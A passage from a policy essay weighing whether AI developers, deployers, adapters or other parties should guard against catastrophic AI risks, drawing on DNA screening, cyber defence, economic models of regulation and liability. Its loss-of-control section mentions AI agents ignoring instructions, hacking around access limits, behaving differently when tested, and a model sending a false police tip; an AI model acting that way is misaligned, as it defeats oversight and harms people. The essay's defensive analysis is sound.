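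Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system for detecting welfare fraud supports the criticism. As MIT Technology Review reported in 2025, the city consulted a council that included people on benefits. The council objected strongly, but the city went ahead with a trial. It dropped the system only after the trial showed that the software was biased and no better than the city's caseworkers.

Consultation can produce information that the organisation lacks. For example, patients who speak little of the local language, or their interpreters, could tell a hospital that nurses write short notes about these patients. The hospital could then test a triage tool on such notes before buying it, but it would be free to ignore what it was told. It could give the patients more influence by agreeing in advance not to launch the tool if it fails that test, and by publishing the patients' requests and its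 reasons for refusing any of them.

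## Can anyone but the developer reduce catastrophic risk?

A triage tool that misranks patients harms them one at a time, so a hospital, a regulator or a group of patients may notice the pattern and stop it. A catastrophe may happen before anyone has that chance. In their survey of experts, Saeri and colleagues called a harm catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

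The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause such a harm by 2030, first if governments and organisations carried on as before, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. The average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for concentration of power. These are opinions, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do. The description of the second scenario was also too brief to show whose efforts the experts had in mind, so we can't tell from the estimates whether developers or others would account for most of the reduction.

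### Should the defences be inside the model or outside it?

Saeri and colleagues think the developer is best placed to prevent the worst harms. One general-purpose model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread false information and design weapons, so a single safeguard in the model can reduce several risks. Someone planning a biological attack may open an account directly with the developer, in which case no buyer's contract would cover him. The developer can still refuse to answer his questions and close his account. Saeri and colleagues doubt that anyone after the developer, such as a deployer or a user, could act early enough or widely enough to stop him.

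In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues accept that developers need safeguards but doubt that society can rely on them alone. One reason is that training gets cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. As more organisations become able to build a capable model, the chance grows that one of them will release it without safeguards. Users can also bypass a model's safeguards, and thieves can steal the model itself. Even safeguards that work prevent some beneficial uses. For example, a filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks students and scientists who want to fight disease.

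The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. But an email filter can spot a suspicious link, and a browser can block a fake login page.

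Bernardi and colleagues offer a scheme for finding such defences. They follow each harm along a chain: a developer builds an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Developers' safeguards act on the first two links. Adaptation, as the researchers call it, acts on the last three:

- **Avoiding** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can keep its employees' contact details away from criminals who want to send them fake emails, and a government can punish those who do.
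- **Defending** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise fake emails and let only a few people open its most sensitive files.
- **Remedying** limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded. The company can keep some false documents among the real ones, so that a thief doesn't know which to trust.

The paper applies this scheme to cyberattacks and loss of control, among other threats. The last row of the table extends it to biology.

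| Threat | Avoiding | Defending | Remedying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on essential services | International agreements to prosecute attackers | Finding and fixing software flaws first | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid |
| Loss of control to AI | No automation of high-stakes decisions until a system has proved trustworthy | Human approval, audits, protection for whistleblowers | Removing harmful systems from their roles |
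| Biological attack | Screening orders for DNA | Early detection of outbreaks; protective equipment | Vaccines and treatment |

Bernardi and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the scheme and make no claim about how well any of them works.

The two positions are mostly about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. Saeri and colleagues doubt what deployers and end users can do. The defences in the table are largely up to DNA suppliers, software makers, power companies and governments, many of which can help without buying any AI. For example, a company that sells DNA can refuse an order that could be used to make a pandemic virus, while a hospital with a triage tool can do almost nothing to stop someone from making one.

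### How long do a developer's safeguards last?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best models anyone can download trail the leading ones by about half a year in cybersecurity. Suppose a developer releases a model in January that is good at breaking into computers, and its safeguards block every harmful request. If the gap stays the same, by July or August anyone will be able to download a model with similar skills and remove any safeguards it has, so the first developer's safeguards will only have delayed the misuse.

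Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. If restricting models gains only a few months, they write, the urgent task is to prepare for when everyone has the ability. They concede that governments have done little to prepare, which takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order.

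A delay of six months is still useful if defenders do something with it. It is long enough for a software company to search its own products with the new model and fix what it finds. It may be too short for a new law. The latest US policy on DNA orders, for example, needs about 11 months from publication to full force, and the White House published it 15 months late. (Epoch AI's estimate is for cybersecurity, so the delay in biology could be longer or shorter.)

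### Biological attacks

To make a virus, an attacker needs its genetic material, a laboratory and practical skill as well as instructions. Many biologists order DNA from companies that build it to a customer's design. These companies can screen each order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations later developed screening software that DNA companies could choose to use.

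The US government later used its research money to encourage screening. A 2024 framework set conditions on where researchers with federal life science funding could buy synthetic DNA (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026.

The new policy is stricter, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. When it takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal life science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology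 (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the old framework relied mostly on suppliers' own statements. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the laboratory. They must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

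But the policy doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, a group that probably includes any terrorist. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next session. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a proposal from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers and test it with audits and mock attacks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) notes that foreign suppliers might adopt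 US rules to keep their American customers, and that Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own screening efforts.

AI developers support such a law. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI developers give up little by asking another industry to do more, but leaders of companies that make DNA also signed the letter.

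Even widespread screening would leave some suppliers that attackers could use. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The first target could be met while almost one supplier in five still did not screen fully. Because an attacker needs only one such supplier, Sentinel Bio also wants policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

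### What the trial with 153 novices shows

If AI doesn't help beginners do the laboratory work, a developer's safeguards matter less against attackers who are beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

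Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. AI seemed to help with parts of the work, though. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

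The trial had only nine successes in total, so it can't rule out a large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of completing the core tasks by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial also tested only models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and beginners working alone. A trained biologist might gain more from AI or need it less.

The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from. A real attacker would have to obtain these, so the trial didn't test how well DNA screening works. But five beginners managed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, which suggests that practical difficulty isn't a complete barrier. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controls on materials are useful whether or not an attacker has AI.

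Developers could not have waited for this trial before acting. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Adding safeguards was reasonable while the answer was unknown, and it remains reasonable as models improve.

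If prevention fails, governments have to limit the outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out further stages of defence for the United States: detection, attribution (finding out who was responsible), response and resilience. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) warns that the US system cannot detect and respond to some classes of threat. These later stages are therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards now.

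### Cyberattacks

Deployers can do much more about cyberattacks, because attackers have to get into somebody's computers. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), about a rise in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the report's main conclusion, that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen". None of the weaknesses was new, but an agent can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

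The attackers combined hacking software with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. A careful developer's safeguards do little to prevent misuse of another developer's open model, so these attacks are good evidence that defences outside the model are needed.

However, the NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about. It says that current AI agents are easy to detect because they make so many attempts, and that future ones may be stealthier. The finding also doesn't mean that organisations will follow good practice. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those with weak defences, and many of these can't afford a security team.

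A week later, the NCSC published a more worrying assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test's designers had not planted a flaw in it. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Installing fixes once a month may have been ordinary good practice for a hospital until recently, but it would now be too slow.

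Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to favour defenders, who can search their own systems and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that the developers of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a computer by mistake, but a hospital using an agent to defend its systems could lose the records for a whole ward.

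The objection about scale is partly right. One bank's precautions don't protect the next bank, and damage of $100 billion would probably require many organisations to fail together, perhaps through a flaw in software they all use. The software's maker can write one fix for everyone, but each organisation still has to install it. Organisations can also limit the damage if attackers get in. A hospital with backup power and a paper triage procedure can keep treating patients while its computers are down.

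Encryption is another defence that deployers have to update. Future quantum computers could break much of the encryption now in use, and the US has published standards for replacements. An AI developer can't make the switch for a hospital, which has to find every device that uses the old methods and get each supplier to replace them.

### Loss of control

An AI system could also cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that its developer and users didn't intend. A deployer can reduce this risk by limiting what the system can reach. Security specialists call this principle "least privilege", meaning that each person or program gets only the access its task requires.

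Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its beds. The agent needs to read the list of free beds and propose moves, but it doesn't need to change prescriptions, send messages outside the hospital or create user accounts. If the hospital's computers block those actions, the agent can't take them even if it ignores its instructions. A similar block on outside websites would have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from sending its false tip to the Philadelphia police. Human approval can add protection for the most serious actions, but reviewers often accept bad recommendations, so removing access the agent doesn't need is safer.

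Limiting a model's access to data can conflict with the developer's safeguards. A model might judge a user's intentions better if it could read the user's emails and search history. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose giving it that access, even to improve safety, because an attacker who took control of the model would get the data too.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They argue that an organisation won't let a system make important decisions until it has behaved well in less important ones, and that a system that took orders too literally would fail those early trials. But a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only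 at first, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will develop like earlier technologies, but it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

One advantage of access limits is that they don't depend on how well a system behaved in tests. But they require secure computers, and an agent skilled at hacking might get round them. Deployers are also under pressure to loosen them, because an agent with more access can do more work. Bernardi and colleagues describe how this could happen across a whole society. Each organisation hands over a few more decisions because the AI seems more efficient, until people can no longer oversee the most important ones.

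A hospital's limits also protect only the hospital's systems. Developers use their most capable models internally before selling them, and no customer can limit what a model does at that stage. Saeri and colleagues' argument seems right here, because if a system escaped control inside the developer's offices, only the developer or a regulator with access could stop it early.

### Concentration of power

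AI could give a few companies or governments so much wealth and influence that nobody could hold them to account. Safeguards in a model do little to prevent this, since the company that controls the model also controls the safeguards. Saeri and colleagues favour action by developers more than other researchers do, but they say this problem comes from the structure of the market and is a matter for competition policy and labour protections more than for developers' safety teams.

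Large buyers have some influence because they choose where their money goes. They can split their purchases between developers, keep their data in a portable format, and avoid contracts that make it expensive to leave. This also protects them from faults that affect everyone using the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reliance on one AI model with the widespread reliance on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a single malicious program could spread through huge numbers of computers.

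A buyer of two AI products still depends on a single company if both contain the same model. A hospital group that chooses triage tools from two adapters, for example, should ask each one which model it uses, because both may rent their model from the same developer.

A single hospital's choice won't noticeably change the market, though a national government's might. Buyers also need alternatives, which they can't create on their own if only a few companies can afford to train the best models. Open-weight models offer one alternative, because a buyer can run them without the developer's continued permission. But more demand for them could encourage developers to release capable models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models, but accept that both could make it harder to control an AI system far more capable than people.

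People's collective influence may also decline. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread widely today partly because governments and companies need people to work, buy and cooperate. If AI replaced much of that work, a strike like the screenwriters' would be less of a threat. Buyers and regulators therefore have a reason to act against the concentration of power while they still have bargaining power.

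### How much does a second barrier add?

None of these defences has to work perfectly if an attacker must get past several of them. Suppose a developer's safeguards fail to stop 10% of attempts to make a dangerous virus, and a DNA supplier's screening also misses 10%. (These numbers are invented, as nobody knows the real failure rates.) If the two fail independently, 100 of 1,000 attempts get past the developer, and 10 of those, or 1% of the total, also get past the supplier.

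But barriers can fail for the same reason. The developer and the supplier might use the same list of dangerous sequences, and an attacker might design one that isn't on it. Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with a simple formula:

P = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

- P is the chance that both barriers fail.
- p is the chance that each barrier fails.
- β (beta) is the share of each barrier's failures that come from a cause they have in common.

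If a fifth of the failures share a cause, β is 0.2. The first part of the formula is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, for attempts that defeat both barriers through the shared cause. The second part is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, for attempts that defeat each barrier separately. Together they come to about 2.6%, so about 26 of the 1,000 attempts succeed instead of 10.

The second barrier is still worth having, since it cuts successful attempts from 100 to 26. But a third barrier with the same weakness would reduce the failure rate only from 2.6% to about 2.1%, because the shared cause would still defeat all three. Removing the shared cause from the first two barriers would reduce the rate to 1%.

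Under the new US policy on DNA orders, NIST will maintain one list of dangerous sequences and the method for deciding what belongs on it. A common list should improve screening at the weakest suppliers, but a dangerous sequence missing from it could get past every supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to authorise tests with new sequences designed by AI. These tests could reveal some of the gaps before an attacker finds them.

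Attackers can also try more than once. With a 2.6% chance of success each time, someone who made 26 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. If a barrier only blocks attempts, the attacker can keep trying. The new policy requires screening systems to report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, so a failed attempt could lead to an arrest before the next one.

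## Does a duty placed on one party lead another to do less?

A second barrier against misuse helps most if the first stays just as strong. But a company may spend less on safety once the law makes another company responsible for it. If a developer relaxed its safeguards until they missed 30% of dangerous attempts instead of 10%, three times as many attempts would reach the next barrier. Economic models give conflicting results on whether a duty on those who adapt AI systems would have this effect on developers, and there is hardly any evidence from real markets.

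### How a weak rule could backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between a developer and an adapter, such as the two companies behind a triage tool. It has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the product's revenue.
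3. The developer pays to bring its model up to some level of safety.
4. The adapter pays to raise that level further, or leaves it as it is.
5. The product earns revenue, and the companies divide it as agreed.

Either company can walk away if it expects a loss, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise, each earns its share of the revenue minus what it spent on safety:

Developer's payoff = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

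Adapter's payoff = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

- β₀ (beta) is the model's safety when the developer hands it over, and β₁ is the finished product's safety.
- r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in.
- δ (delta) is the developer's share of the revenue.
- c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for the developer and the adapter.

Cost rises with the square of the improvement, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. Each company therefore stops adding safety when a little more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue.

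Suppose r and both cost figures are 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. Without any rules, the developer raises the model's safety to 0.25 and the adapter adds another 0.25, for a final safety of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the adapter to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's current level. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. The adapter would then receive 0.245 and spend 0.2401, leaving it 0.0049, just enough to stay in business. The developer would receive 0.245 and spend nothing, so it would keep more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's final safety falls to 0.49.

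The same formulas show what other rules would do:

| Minimum standards | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 for the adapter | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the adapter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

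A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a lower standard could reduce safety more. In this example, any standard for the adapter between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop investing, and the adapter then does only what the law requires. A standard just above 0.375 would therefore make the product about a quarter less safe. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save, so it keeps investing as before.

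Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the adapter will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share. In their simulations, the range of harmful standards is wider when the developer's share is larger. Letting the companies agree on the split after they hear about the rule doesn't remove the problem. With a standard of 0.49, the developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, but final safety is still 0.49.

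If a safety standard is at least as high as the level companies would have reached anyway, any product that meets it is at least as safe as before. A regulator could therefore avoid making products less safe by finding out how safe they already are and setting the standard no lower. That is harder when adapters differ. In one simulation with three adapters, a single minimum for all of them made two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum for the developer prevented this.

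### Why companies might want to be regulated

In the last row of the table, both companies earn more than without rules, and the product is twice as safe. They could have chosen those levels without a regulator, but neither could trust the other to keep to them.

Suppose the developer and the adapter agree that the developer will bring the product to 0.5 and the adapter will then bring it to 1. The developer invests first. The adapter would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise, but 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75. If it stops there, the developer earns 0.125, less than it would have with no agreement. The developer foresees this, so it doesn't make the larger investment. A legal minimum solves the problem because the adapter can no longer stop early.

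Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a commitment device. They prove that, for any split that gives both companies a share, slightly higher minimums for both can leave each better off than having no rules. The developer's minimum goes up by a small amount and the adapter's by twice as much, so each company does the same amount of extra work.

They suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. Companies can also have less admirable reasons, such as knowing that a smaller competitor will find it harder to afford compliance. If the two companies could measure safety well enough to convince a court, they could write the promise into a contract and wouldn't need a regulator.

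A strict standard for the adapter alone also brings final safety to 1 in this example. But the developer does only enough to keep the adapter from leaving the market, and the adapter earns nothing, so one unexpected cost would drive it out.

### How realistic is the backfiring model?

In the model, safer products earn more, so the developer does some safety work voluntarily and can cut back on it under a weak rule. But buyers often can't tell how safe a product is. If safety earned no revenue, the developer would do no voluntary safety work, and a weak rule couldn't lead it to do less. Hospitals that test their tools and reject bad ones make the assumption that safety earns revenue more realistic, so a weak rule may be most dangerous where buyers are most careful.

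In the model, safety is also a single number, so safety added by the adapter can replace safety added by the developer. This is roughly true for some risks. For example, either company could correct a triage tool that misreads short notes. But improving how the tool ranks patients doesn't stop the underlying AI model from helping a hacker, so the developer can't leave that risk to the adapter. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers can limit some risks, such as an agent revealing sensitive training data, more reliably than adapters can by each acting separately. Other risks appear only once someone has connected the agent to particular tools.

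The analysis also assumes that the adapter can only make the AI model it receives safer or leave its safety unchanged. It therefore leaves out one of the main worries about adapters, that they may remove a developer's safeguards.

Enforcement is perfect in the game, and both companies expect it to be. Real enforcement can be so weak that nobody knows how many organisations comply, as with New York's hiring law. A developer that couldn't rely on adapters to obey the rule would have less reason to cut back on safety. But if it cut back anyway, the product could be less safe than the legal minimum.

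Finally, the payoffs count only the companies' revenue and costs. They leave out harm to a patient in the waiting room, so a rule that makes both companies better off isn't necessarily the best rule for patients. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds a similar gap among deployers, because a deployer that checks its AI carefully pays the whole cost while others gain most of the benefit by learning from its methods. In the paper's model, deployers stop checking altogether if they bear none of the cost of failures.

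### A model in which weak rules do no harm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result. It models one developer that serves several competing adapters, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or customers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

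Suppose each agency wants its chatbot to have safety training worth 1,000 of the agency's own examples. If the developer's training is worth 400, the agency adds 600. A legal minimum of 900 for the agencies changes nothing, since they already reach 1,000. A minimum of 1,200 forces them to do more, and the developer does at least as much as before. (The numbers are invented, but the responses follow from Tsoy's results.)

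A duty on the developer leads the agencies to do less. If the law raises the developer's contribution from 400 to 700, each agency cuts its own from 600 to 300, so the total stays at 1,000 and nobody's safety changes. The total rises only if the law requires the developer to contribute more than 1,000. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a higher standard for the developer raises final safety, because the adapter adds the same amount whatever it receives.

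The two models probably give different results for weak rules because the companies agree on payment at different times. In Laufer and colleagues' game, they agree how to split the money before the developer does its safety work, so the developer gains nothing by reducing the adapter's costs. In Tsoy's, they negotiate the fee afterwards, so the developer can charge the agencies for the work it saves them. Real contracts have features of both, since a developer sets a price after building an AI model but may later change the model without changing the price.

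The developer in Tsoy's model may still invest too little in safety. The agencies would pay for more safety if they negotiated as a group, but each negotiates alone and the developer receives only part of what its work is worth to them. A moderate standard for the developer or a subsidy could correct this. By contrast, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

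The main version of Tsoy's model leaves out customer harm that companies don't pay for. In an extension that includes it, the best level of safety spending can be lower than in the main version. Safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so companies sell more, and some harm occurs with every sale however much they spend on training. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether rules for adapters would weaken a developer's safeguards against biological or cyber attacks.

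### Are there real cases?

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a developer doing less safety work because the law required adapters or deployers to do more. To find one, researchers would need a rule that applied mainly to adapters or deployers, and figures on the developer's safety work before and after the rule. The EU's rules for high-risk systems might provide a test, but they haven't taken effect yet.

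SCHUFA and Workday each argued that their customers made the decisions. This shows that some companies have a motive to do less when another party has a duty, but trying to pass on responsibility isn't the same as cutting back on safety in response to a rule.

Sexual images made without consent are a better test, though still a weak one. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 puts duties on people who knowingly publish such images and on platforms that host them, as an essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. Leading model developers separately promised to test their models for this problem. When Reuters reporters tested four chatbots, only Grok complied with their requests, so the duties on others did not lead every developer to drop its safeguards. Grok's developer has the same owner as the platform X, so it wasn't leaving the work to an unrelated company.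 However, taking down an image can't undo its creation, so developers had little chance to rely on platforms anyway.

A duty on one company can also make another do more. The GSA clause requires suppliers to pass some of their duties to the subcontractors that handle government data. An adapter that has to prove its product is safe has a reason to choose a developer that will share test results. Neither model includes this pressure on developers, which depends on the adapter having other developers to choose from.

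### Should rules apply to adapters or developers?

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) worry that companies and individuals who modify other developers' models can remove safeguards or make the models more capable. They sometimes remove safeguards by accident, since further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. As for capability, most of the techniques tested in research the paper cites improved a model's results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

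Regulating all of these adapters directly would be difficult. The website Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models in early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Their makers range from hobbyists to multinational companies. Many adapters can't see how the original developer trained the model, so they may weaken a safeguard without knowing it. A small company might leave the market because it can't afford to comply, or ignore the rules because it doesn't expect anyone to check.

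Williams and colleagues therefore want to begin with the developers, who are fewer and richer. The law could require developers to:

- test how dangerous a model could become if someone modified it;
- watch for customers who train it on, say, data about chemical weapons, and cut off their access;
- check who a customer is before allowing major changes;
- leave a margin of safety for changes that customers are likely to make;
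- tell adapters about the model's limits and which changes are unsafe.

Many developers already take some of these measures, but most of the measures don't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't watch or cut off someone who has downloaded the model. Developers also can't foresee every change to their models, and may protect themselves by banning useful changes or by storing customers' data for long periods. And if the law covered only developers, a regulator couldn't act directly against an adapter who had made a model dangerous.

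For that reason, Williams and colleagues would keep open the option of regulating a small group of adapters. The rules would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the adapter either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason, such as a warning from the developer, to think the risk might have become unacceptable. The adapter would have to register, then show that its changes were safe or that it had dealt with the danger. Most companies that build triage tools would probably have no duties under these rules.

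They would wait for evidence before introducing these rules, because they found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". That may be because few cases exist, or because investigators seldom check whether someone modified the model. Waiting is reasonable for ordinary errors that a regulator can correct later, but it is riskier for a model that could help someone make a virus, because the first verified case might be a catastrophe.

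The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes that deployers assess only the harms that could follow from their own use of AI. A hospital would assess which patients its triage tool might rank too low, but wouldn't have to consider whether the underlying model could help design a weapon. This fits well with what each party knows. It also largely avoids the problem of one party's duty leading another to do less, because the hospital's assessment doesn't replace the developer's.

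The essay is more sceptical than Williams and colleagues about rules that focus on models. It argues that developers can't predict everything people will do with a chatbot, and that very long conversations can make a model's safety training less effective. It also warns against letting each company check only its own part. A model might summarise notes accurately and an adapter's threshold might work well in tests, yet the tool could still fail at a hospital where nurses write very short notes for some patients. The essay therefore recommends that policymakers first map all the people, organisations and technology involved in a harm, and then decide who should do what.

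Someone other than the developer or deployer may be best placed to act. The essay suggests that the companies that compile training data are better placed than developers to deal with sexual images in it, because cleaning one collection protects every model trained on it. These companies could find the images with help from charities that victims already trust.

### Who should pay for the harm?

The law can make one company pay when something goes wrong, instead of telling each company what to do. A common principle is to choose the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) uses this principle to argue that developers shouldn't usually be liable when customers use their tools to break financial law.

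The cheapest party depends on how many products have the same fault. Suppose a fault in a triage tool causes $100,000 of harm a year. The adapter could fix it for $5,000, the hospital could work around it for $40,000, and the developer could correct the model for $300,000. If only this tool has the fault, the adapter should be liable. But if 100 adapters would each have to spend $5,000 on the same fault, it's cheaper for the developer to fix the model once. (These figures are invented too.)

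A court may not be able to find out which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" to describe how little companies can see of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. An injured patient can usually see even less. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from US law on cleaning up polluted land, which puts the burden of proof on each company that contributed to the pollution.

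Often, several parties could each have made a harm less likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little to prevent it. This is close to the backfiring argument, and is a reason to leave both the developer and the adapter with some liability.

But a law that divides existing liability between developers and adapters may change less than it seems to. In Tsoy's model, a developer that has to pay part of the compensation charges adapters higher fees, and neither company changes its safety work. Williams and colleagues point out that companies can also shift the cost by contract, with one promising to cover the other's losses. Tsoy's result assumes that everyone can pay. If a patient wins $1 million and the adapter that owes 80% of it is bankrupt, she may receive only $200,000.

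"Joint and several liability" would protect an injured person by letting her collect the full amount from any company that was partly at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes this rule for cases where two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused a single harm. In its experiment, mock jurors moved some of the blame from the AI system to the person using it, who may be less able to pay than a company. The results also suggest that jurors wouldn't find an innocent company at fault just to make sure the victim got paid. The paper acknowledges that the rule might slow the deployment of AI. It could also be hard on a small hospital that was 5% at fault but had to pay everyone else's share.

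Liability can also shift when someone changes the product. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that a developer should owe less, and the deployer or user more, if someone downstream has removed the developer's safeguards. EU law already does something similar for high-risk systems. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, a company that substantially modifies such a system takes on the legal duties of its provider. But the EU's revised product liability law makes the manufacturers of defective software and components strictly liable, which means that a victim needn't prove the manufacturer was careless. A developer therefore can't assume that only whoever modified its product will have to pay.

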